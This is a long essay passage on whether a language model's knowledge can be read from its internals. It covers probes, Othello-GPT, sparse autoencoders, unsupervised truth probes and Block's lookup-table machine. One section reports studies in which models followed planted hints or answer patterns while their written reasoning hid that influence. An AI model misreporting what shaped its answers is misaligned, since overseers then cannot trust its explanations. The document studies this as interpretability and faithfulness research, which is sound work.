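In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues tried to test more directly whether a model has access to its own activations. They sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

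Singh and colleagues found that it did not need to. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In one version of the task, the labels had originally matched a moral distinction between the sentences. When the researchers removed this connection between labels and meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

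They obtained a similar result on a test of whether models know how strongly they hold conflicting beliefs. Researchers had told a model, for instance, that the capital of France was Rome, measured the strength of the true and false beliefs in its activations, and asked it to predict which of three levels each strength fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true belief and 54% about the false one. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% and 55% of the time. The models' success on these tasks is therefore not evidence of privileged access, though it doesn't rule out such access either.

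Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their activations, using a task whose text did not reveal what to control. They had a model repeat a fixed sentence fifty times and told it to maximise the score it received after each repetition. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, produced the score by measuring something like how positively the network represented the sentence. In other sessions, they rewarded the opposite or gave random scores.

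Over a session, the models' activations often became more positive, but this also happened when the scores were random. Aoki and colleagues compared sessions with opposite rewards in 120 combinations of model, layer, dataset and measure. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45, but all the effects were small, and the significant results came mostly from one dataset and one model. The study gives at most weak evidence of control through privileged access. As Aoki and colleagues say, failure at this task does not prove that models lack the ability.

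Lindsey found clearer control in a much easier task. When he told Claude models to think about aquariums while they wrote an unrelated sentence, their activations represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to. Most of the models, rather like people, still represented the word a little when he told them not to think about it. But the instruction named what to control, so a model could know what to do without privileged access.

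### Explaining how an answer came about

Users more often want to know how a model got its answer than what it is thinking about. Lindsey notes that models can describe their calculations inaccurately. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers in 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got this answer, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

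That is a good description of how children learn to add, and it presumably appeared many times in the model's training text. But the model's own method of adding developed through changes to its weights during training, and nobody had written a description of that method for it to learn. It would probably have given the same explanation if it had added the numbers in some third way, so the explanation is ungrounded as well as inaccurate.

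The same research examined how the model distinguishes people it knows about from people it does not. As Lindsey describes it, the mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar seems to operate separately from the one that retrieves facts about the person. So a model can give a sensible answer about what it knows without inspecting that knowledge, much as a student may judge whether they know a chapter by whether it looks familiar.

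An explanation written before the answer is more likely to be accurate than one written after it. If a model writes out the column addition first, the later tokens depend on the earlier ones, so the written steps may be how it reaches the sum. Reasoning models do this on a much larger scale. But written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. The shoppers similarly explained their choice of stockings without mentioning that position had influenced it.

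Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reasoning models still often failed to disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often changed their answers to match the hint, but their written reasoning usually did not mention it. Newer models may disclose such influences more often.

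The omission need not be deliberate. Aoki and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which reasoning models had less control over the content of their written reasoning than over their final answers. A model may also have no record of what influenced it, as the shoppers had none. The experimenters discovered the hint's influence by asking the same question with and without it and comparing the answers, which did not require looking inside the network.

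## Why can we not look inside and read what a machine knows?

Schank and Owens thought we could learn what a machine knows only by asking it questions and observing it. This is puzzling, because a programmer can stop a computer at any moment and print every number in its memory. Schank's own notation shows why even a readable memory does not settle what a program knows.

### What makes a symbol stand for something

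Schank and Owens considered storing each fact as an English sentence. Anyone who opened the program could then read its contents, but the program could do very little with them. "John took a bus to New York" and "John went to New York by bus" report the same trip, but a program that only compares strings of letters could not detect this. "John took an aspirin" looks like the first sentence but describes a different kind of event. So Schank's notation put the bus trip under PTRANS and the aspirin under INGEST, with John's mouth as the destination. The notation worked well for simple actions, but it took about two pages to represent a fifty-dollar bet between John and Sam on the World Series.

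Whether PTRANS stands for movement depends on the program's rules for using it, not on its being short for "physical transfer". Suppose we replace PTRANS with Q7 everywhere in the code, JOHN with Q8 and NEW-YORK with Q9. A rule that puts a travelling object at its destination will now put Q8 at Q9, and the program will reason about the trip as well as before. Now suppose we restore the names but delete every rule that mentions PTRANS. People can read the entry again, but the program can't conclude from it that John is in New York, or anything else.

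The entry therefore stands for John's trip only because of how the rest of the program uses it. Schank and Owens made roughly the same point, writing that a machine's processes can have meaning only if a consistent scheme ties its structures to ideas. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had complained in 1976 that his colleagues gave their procedures flattering names such as UNDERSTAND. He suggested renaming the procedure G0034 and seeing whether it still impressed anyone.

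Inspection is still possible, since the rules are in the program too. A patient reader can study them, as the chemist did when she found no check for missing facts. For programs of that size, the 1987 sentence about asking and observing is hard to defend.

This claim is easier to defend for language models, which have no named rules. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels: the problem the system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers chose a language model's training objective, understand the chips that run it, and can write down every multiplication it performs. But nobody can tell from those multiplications how the model decides that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

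### Leibniz's mill

In the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception could not be mechanical.

Leibniz's conclusion does not follow for every mental capacity. Someone who walked around inside an enormous pocket calculator would see switches but no multiplication, even though the calculator multiplies. To recognise the multiplication, he would have to learn which patterns of switches stand for which numbers, then follow them from the keys to the display. Leibniz was writing about perception, which he would not have compared to arithmetic, so this reply may not satisfy anyone worried about experience. But it suggests that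 someone looking for knowledge inside a machine needs a guide to what its parts represent.

Coyne sets Schank's idea of internal knowledge against the objections of several critics of AI: Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who wrote on the design of computer systems, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. They thought there would be no such knowledge to point to, because no basic set of formal statements accounts for everything a person knows in a situation. A baker with thirty years' experience can list rules about dough, but she makes up the list when someone asks. She would give a chemist a different list from the one she would give a child, and neither list would let them feel when the dough is ready. According to Coyne, Schank replied that people have "compiled" such knowledge, much as software turns readable code into instructions that only the machine can use.

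The objection works well against anyone who expects to find sentences in the baker's head, but less well against inspection in general, because her hands still respond to the dough through her nervous system, and a scientist could study how. It also gives researchers good reason to be careful about method. If people make lists of knowledge for a purpose, they also make the categories they bring to a network for a purpose, and the network may use different ones.

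### Probes

The usual way to look for a particular piece of information is to train a probe. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the method. Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer of a network registers that a text mentions a politician. They run the model on many texts, some with politicians and some without, and record the layer's activations each time as a list of numbers, **x**. They then fit a list of weights, **w**, and a single number, b, so that the score

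**w** · **x** + b

is positive for texts with politicians and negative for the rest. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. With only two activations, the weights might be 2 and −1 and b might be −3. A text with activations 4 and 1 scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the probe reports a politician. A text with activations 1 and 2 scores 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, so it doesn't. Geometrically, the probe is a flat surface with the politicians on one side.

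If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information that correlates with the labels and that a weighted sum can extract. But if all the other texts were about vegetables, the probe may be detecting people in general, or politics, instead of the intended subject. The probe's success also doesn't show that the network ever uses the information.

A small model called Othello-GPT is the best-known example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour, so a single move can alter much of the board. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it nearly always produced legal moves. Li and colleagues had left a quarter of the possible openings, and the games that followed from them, out of its training, and it nearly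 always produced legal moves in those games too.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but such probes can do a lot of computing themselves, so they might have partly worked out the board rather than found it in the activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this doubt by changing the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether it was black or white. Linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly.

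The linear probes failed at first because the researchers classified the discs differently from the model. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. A successful probe can also mislead. When Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes had found, the squares were arranged roughly like a board. But they also saw a fainter, more jumbled version of this pattern with probes trained on random transformations of the moves, even though these involved no trained model. Beckmann and Queloz found a clearer grid with Nanda's probes, but they admit that the method may produce some of it.

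### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations so that a probe would read a black disc as white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

Li compares the model to a crow outside a window that hears two friends calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call is legal only in the new position. This would make it very hard to believe that the crow was merely repeating sounds.

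An experiment like this shows that the altered activations affect the output as a record of the board should, but not that the model always relies on them. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT seemed to depend less on its record of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are empty.

Very large changes are harder to interpret. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction influences what the model says about the bridge, but its effect at that strength is a poor guide to what it does at normal levels. The same worry applies to the injected concepts in the experiments on introspection.

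### Features

Researchers can use probes to find only what they think to look for. They would also like to list everything a network represents, but they cannot do so by studying its units one at a time. A network seems to represent many more things, called features, than it has units, by giving each feature a direction that slightly overlaps with the others. One unit may therefore help represent dozens or hundreds of unrelated features.

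A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features. It rebuilds each list of activations from a large stock of directions, **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, in amounts f₁, f₂ and so on:

**x** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ

Training penalises it for rebuilding **x** badly and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the amounts are zero for any one text. Researchers then read the texts in which a direction is most active and name it. This method produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. A feature for transport infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

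A good decomposition gives a much shorter description of the activations, and some of its directions pass the test of intervention. It is less certain that the network itself uses the same set of directions. Sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several or absorb one into another. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also produced features with plausible interpretations from networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so finding a direction that a person can name is not enough to show that a model has the concept. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers have proposed remedies for several of these faults.

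### Looking for truth without labels

To find out what a model represents as true, regardless of its output, a researcher could train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But the probe might only learn to imitate those people's judgments, and it would be hard to check on questions that nobody can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need these labels.

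They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one that answered yes and one that answered no. Exactly one of the two is right. A probe gives the first a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻, and training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises it unless one of the two is close to 0. Some examples:

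| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The first and last rows get the same score, so a probe that gets everything backwards scores as well as one that gets everything right, and someone must find out by other means which kind they have. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of the "yes" texts from each "yes" text's activations, and did the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe could not just detect the word "yes".

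Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a prompt led models to give wrong answers. These results suggested that a model's activations could contain the right answer even when its reply was wrong.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that truth isn't the only property that separates a statement from its negation. Being widely believed, or being what an encyclopedia would say, separates them nearly as well, and the formula cannot distinguish these properties from truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple factual statements and their negations, the probes satisfied the formula well but were poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

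Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed the same year how serious this problem can be. They added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews and asked whether each review was positive. A probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by favouring "yes" after "banana" and "no" after "shed", and in their experiment the probes learned to distinguish reviews ending in "banana" from those ending in "shed".

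Probes trained on statements labelled true or false also had trouble. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some worked on ordinary statements but failed on statements containing "not". A probe that accepts both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" has not found what the model believes about Paris. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues used two directions instead of one and could separate true statements from false ones, with or without "not".

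### When would an internal state be a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on these failures in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) to propose four conditions an internal state must meet to count as something like a belief.

- Accuracy. The state should mostly match the truth on matters where the model has had a good chance to learn it. False beliefs are still possible, but a state that is right half the time is not tracking anything.
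- Coherence. If the state marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should respect other logical connections as well.
- Uniformity. The same method should read the state on different subjects. A probe that works on cities should not need replacing for chemistry.
- Use. The model must rely on the state when it produces its output.

The banana probe is inaccurate, and the probe that failed on "not" is incoherent. Othello-GPT's board meets all four conditions fairly well, although it only covers 64 squares. The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how much of each is enough. That seems reasonable, since people's beliefs are not very coherent either.

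Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four conditions. A woman's belief about Canberra and her belief about where she left her keys might depend on quite different processes in her brain, but both would still be beliefs. Uniformity seems to matter more as a safeguard for the researcher than as a requirement for belief. A researcher who may fit a new probe to every topic can find almost anything, and using a single probe that works on all of them makes it harder for her to fool herself.

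### Known and unknown names

Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises familiar names and found features, active by default, that push the model to say it cannot answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features that suppress the default ones, and the model says that he plays basketball. With an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

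This looks like the check that the chemist failed to find in her program. A state inside the network indicates whether it has the relevant knowledge and affects whether the model answers. In 2025, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in the Gemma models and used them to make a model decline questions about famous people or invent facts about unknown ones.

The check is crude, however. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers think that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model had no particular paper to offer. An observer who saw only the wrong answer might conclude that the model had no sense of what it knows. A more accurate diagnosis is that it treated familiarity with his name as knowledge of his papers. Beckmann and Queloz describe such features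 as scattered, isolated checks.

### Knowledge that a model does not state

A model may also know more than its answers show. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues measured this in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and scored them all. They defined a model's knowledge of the question as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, so a model that ranks five pairs correctly gets 5/6, or about 83%.

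They calculated this in two ways. One set of scores used only the probabilities that the model gave to its outputs, including its own judgement of whether an answer was true. The other used a probe on the model's activations. In three models that anyone can download, the probe's scores were on average 40% higher in relative terms. For some questions, the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

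People are in this position when they can't recall a name but would recognise it, as happened with J. T. Hart's participants. The comparison is imperfect because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on answers marked right or wrong. The training questions were different from the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the tested facts from them, but it may have learned what wrong answers tend to look like. Some of the 40% could therefore reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model knows.

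If most of the gap is real, a user who relied on asking would underestimate these models, no matter how often she repeated the question. She might do better with a different question, such as one that asks the model to choose between two answers.

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the contents that a model could put into words. Their method, which they call the Jacobian lens, takes the activations at one layer and works out how a tiny change in them would affect the network's last layer, now or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

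J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the network's final step gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those that similar activations tend, on average, to make the model say. The averaging is meant to remove the peculiarities of any one prompt, so a word can score highly even if the model never says it this time.

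In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one depth in the network and "seven" at a later one. They then tested whether such contents affect what the model says. They asked it to think of a sport and name it, and it said soccer. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it said rugby.

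That could be because the lens selects directions that influence the model's output. To test whether this was the full explanation, the researchers took a broader representation of each concept and split it into the part that the lens captures and the rest. The captured part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. The model apparently cannot report most of what it represents about soccer.

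The lens also distinguishes between using information and having it available to report. A model predicting the next word of a passage supplied the adjective "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens while the model read the passage. When Gurnee and colleagues asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear as the model read the same words. So the network can use information that isn't available for it to report, and an experimenter's question can make that information available rather than just reveal a state that was already there.

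*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) points to another split. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, Gurnee's team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part of the model's internal activity that the lens captures. When asked, the model said the language was French and gave the old currency as the franc. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. One would have to say that the model knew the language when writing but was wrong about it when answering questions.

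In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some contents are available for reasoning and report, but doubt that the lens finds exactly those. The lens works with single tokens, so it lists "dog" and "DOG" separately and may have no entry for "sheepdog". They point out that a method that selects directions for their effect on output will naturally find influential ones. They still think the results are significant, because nothing in the method guaranteed that replacing "ant" with "spider" in the middle of a problem would change the number of legs from six to eight. Anthropic invited these comments on its own work, and they include a partial replication by Nanda on a model that Anthropic did not make.

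### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have some understanding, which they take to be a grasp of connections. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence.

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this for names, descriptions and pictures.
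- Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts into facts and keeps them up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one rule that covers them all.

Their main example of the third is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 0 comes after 112. On this loop, 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. The network soon got every sum in its training set right and nearly all the others wrong, as we would expect from memorising. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get the others right too.

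Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network represented each number as a turn around a circle. A turn of 55/113 followed by one of 71/113 makes one full circle and 13/113 of another, which ends at 13. The network used five circles at once, with a different turning speed on each, because a single circle gives nearby answers such as 12 and 14 almost the same score as 13. The researchers then disabled everything else to measure how well this method worked alone, and found that it had been developing long before the test scores jumped.

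Whether this counts as understanding depends on what else understanding requires. A pocket calculator also contains a general method for addition, but few people think it understands sums. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network learned its method by itself, but a copy of the finished circuit would work the same way without that history.

Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about larger models, which combine good methods with memorised answers and crude shortcuts. In one case, researchers found a circuit that follows the form of a logical argument, but absurd content could still override the logic. The model was less willing to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we cannot tell, even from wide success in behaviour, whether a model relies on a unifying principle or many shortcuts. They put this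 a little too strongly, because the small network's scores on unfamiliar sums were the first sign that it had stopped relying on memory, though they could not show that it was using circles.

### Is inspection independent of behaviour?

Taken literally, the 1987 claim is now false, because researchers can find and change the states in Claude and Gemma that indicate whether a name is familiar.

Schank and Owens could fairly ask how anyone knows what the internal states are. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, and they judge an intervention by what the model outputs next. Gurnee and colleagues go further and define their lens by its effect on output. If researchers must rely on behaviour to interpret the findings of every inspection method, then inspection may seem to be only an indirect way of observing behaviour.

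The history of the thermometer suggests that this is too pessimistic. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold. Later they used thermometers to correct those feelings. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer there hardly moves, and we now trust the thermometer. People can rely on a cruder standard while learning to use an instrument, and still use the instrument to correct that standard in a particular case.

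People came to trust thermometers because different kinds agreed with one another and their readings fitted simple laws. Interpretability has less of this support so far. Othello-GPT is its best case, since anyone can work out the true board from the moves without consulting the model. We have no such independent record of what a model believes. When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, the probe may have found knowledge that the answer doesn't reflect. It may also have picked up what most people think, or an irrelevant feature of the text, such as the word "banana".

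Researchers can settle some of these disagreements by looking for other effects. If a model knows an answer that it never gives, that knowledge should affect something else it does. For example, the model might use the answer in a related inference, or its behaviour might change when someone alters the state that the probe reads. If nothing the model did under any condition depended on that state, the state would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, and there would be little reason to call it knowledge. In that sense the final test is still behaviour, including behaviour that no questioner could produce by talking to the machine.

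Most people who question a model can judge it only by its behaviour. The companies that make the strongest models seldom release the weights, so an outsider cannot look inside Claude to find out what it knows.

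## Could a machine answer well and understand nothing?

The chemist in the first section changed her mind about a program when she read its code and found only stored replies. A defender of the identity claim could reply that a single question the programmer hadn't anticipated would have exposed the program without anyone reading its code. The American philosopher Ned Block ruled out this reply in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by imagining a machine whose programmers had anticipated every question. The mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy had briefly suggested such a machine in 1956, but Block worked out the argument in detail.

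### A definition without a judge

Block wanted to refute the strongest version of the behaviourist view of intelligence, so he first improved the view. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

The crudest version of the view defines intelligence as passing Turing's test. This makes the test infallible, so nobody could ask whether a machine had passed by luck. A better version defines intelligence as a disposition to pass, but it still relies on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a program like ELIZA. Block thought it silly to make a machine's intelligence depend on how gullible its judges are. He therefore removed the judges from the definition and granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds.

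He also replaced the disposition to answer sensibly with a capacity, because a clever prisoner who plays dumb could answer sensibly but is not disposed to. He then defined conversational intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any remarks.

The usual objections to behaviourism have little force against this definition. Many of them rely on actors. A man who feels no pain can groan and limp as if he did, so a tendency to groan and limp is not enough for pain. But pretending to be intelligent in every possible conversation seems to require intelligence. Block set out to describe something that could do it without being intelligent.

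### The look-up table machine

Later writers call Block's machine Blockhead. It works like this:

1. The programmers consider every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and an hour has room for only so many, so the number of strings is finite.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing they imagine a particular person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
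3. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string.
4. The interrogator types another sentence. The machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Suppose the interrogator asks whether Aunt Bertha likes opera, and the machine picks a string in which she complains about ticket prices. If the interrogator then asks how much she would pay, the machine searches only strings that contain the complaint. Its answer will fit, because the programmers kept only conversations that made sense from beginning to end.

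The machine has the capacity the definition requires, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it there. Block compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by using each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, we can't judge his own ability from these games.

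Block rejects the objection that programmers supply the intelligence of every machine. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents did much to produce it.

In Block's view, the machine is unintelligent because it only matches strings. The programmers' role can't be the reason, since he says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by cosmic accident. He admits that he can't say how much richer the processing would have to be to count as intelligent. He thinks he doesn't need to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without knowing exactly what life is.

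Block argues for psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He rules out one kind of processing, but any number of others may be good enough, including kinds unlike ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently.

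Some critics still defend judging intelligence by behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami argued in 2005 that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, makes it unintelligent. This is hard to maintain if the machine would reply sensibly to everything. A behaviourist might do better to call the machine intelligent, but would then have to say the same of the tapes that came about by accident.

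### How big would it be?

The machine would have to be absurdly large. Take a conversation of only 100 words, and suppose that each word comes from a vocabulary of 20,000. The number of possible strings is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

Most of these strings are nonsense, but throwing out the nonsense would not help much, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's own estimate is for a full hour, which he takes to be about 100 sentences of 20 words each. He assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ such sentences make sense, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings of 100 sentences.

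The programmers could save space by storing a tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point in the conversation. The number of possibilities then depends only on the interrogator's fifty sentences, which reduces the total to about 10⁷⁵⁰. Storing one reply on every atom in the observable universe would let the machine answer five questions, which takes about 10⁷⁵ replies, but there would not be enough atoms for a sixth.

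Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist claims to define what intelligence is, so if he were right, an unintelligent machine that could answer everything sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. But we can describe such a machine without contradiction, even if it would be too big to fit in the universe. Block adds that physics might allow the machine if matter were infinitely divisible, and he imagines creatures the size of electrons doing the recording for us.

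This reply seems right about the identity claim, but it doesn't affect the evidence claim, which the size of the machine even supports. A teacher needn't worry that a pupil has memorised the answer to every possible sum, because no pupil could. If a machine in our universe gives sensible answers to a long series of questions that nobody could have predicted, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

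The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought intelligence consisted largely of avoiding searches that grow exponentially. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding this condition to the definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition now refers to what goes on inside. He also thinks the condition may be too strict. Human thinking might involve exponential searches that stay small enough for everyday purposes, and it would be odd to call people unintelligent for that.

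Block's most practical suggestion, which gets less attention, is a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's. His original machine never makes a mistake, but people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could be much smaller. ELIZA fooled judges in 23% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games with no stored conversations, so a hybrid might do quite well at small talk. The size of the full table doesn't rule out a machine like this, so we would have to ask it harder and less predictable questions.

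### Tables and rules

A language model is too small to be Block's machine. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights (about 4 × 10¹¹), whereas the table needs about 10⁷⁵ entries by the fifth question. But a model could still resemble the hybrid. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the worry that models memorise a vast number of answers and adapt them to new questions with shallow rules of thumb.

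A general method can handle new cases that a table doesn't cover. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. A pupil who has learned long multiplication can work it out.

A table and a rule also differ in how they grow. The small network in the previous section added numbers on a loop of 113, and a table would need an entry for each of the 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. The network's method of turning around circles covers them all, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that the network discarded what it had memorised once it had found this method. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the difference in terms of compression. A memoriser's description gets longer with every example it has to cover, while the length of a real rule depends on how complicated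 the regularity is.

Compression alone is not enough for understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* also requires the rule to capture something stable about its subject. A student might notice that the longest option is usually the right one in her chemistry teacher's old exams. Her rule fits in a sentence and may help her pass the next exam, but it has nothing to do with chemistry and will fail as soon as another teacher sets the questions. A single system can also understand some subjects and rely on memorised answers for others. The useful question about a language model is therefore which of its answers come from a table, a crude rule or a good rule.

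Schank raised a similar question about his colleagues' programs. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, obeyed typed instructions in a very limited domain, and according to Schank it worked on 31 examples. He said anyone could get the same performance in a day by matching 31 strings with 31 behaviours. People admired SHRDLU because they believed it worked in the right way and would "scale up" to other sentences, but Schank doubted it would.

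When Schank arrived at Yale in 1974, a colleague had a program that could recognise the spoken numbers from one to ten, and Schank wanted to know how it worked. If it compared each sound with ten stored samples, he did not count it as AI, because the method was unlikely to work for every word in English. He admits that the story later bothered him, because by 1991 one could imagine a computer that stored a sample of every word. This would not have bothered Block, who thought that a lookup table lacked intelligence whatever its size. Schank seems to have cared about the method mainly as a guide to what the program would do next.

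### What Schank's programs did with a story

Searle aimed his argument at a program very different from a lookup table. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson thought that people understand stories using scripts, which are lists of what normally happens in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for example, a customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. A storyteller can skip most of this because the listener already knows it.

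In Searle's first example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. In the second, a man orders a hamburger, is very pleased with it, and gives the waitress a large tip before he pays the bill. Neither story mentions eating, but anyone who hears them will say that only the second man ate his hamburger. Schank's programs could give the same answers. In the first story, the man departs from the script before he eats. In the second, ordering and paying match steps in the script, so a program can fill in the meal between them.

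Schank's students built the program SAM in the mid-1970s. It could summarise, paraphrase and translate newspaper stories and answer questions about them, but it was slow and could only read a few stories. A faster successor, FRUMP, looked only for the gist. It covered roughly fifty subjects and succeeded with about 75% of the stories on them. The Defense Department wanted to use it, so Schank hired people to code in more knowledge, but after a year FRUMP had improved only slightly.

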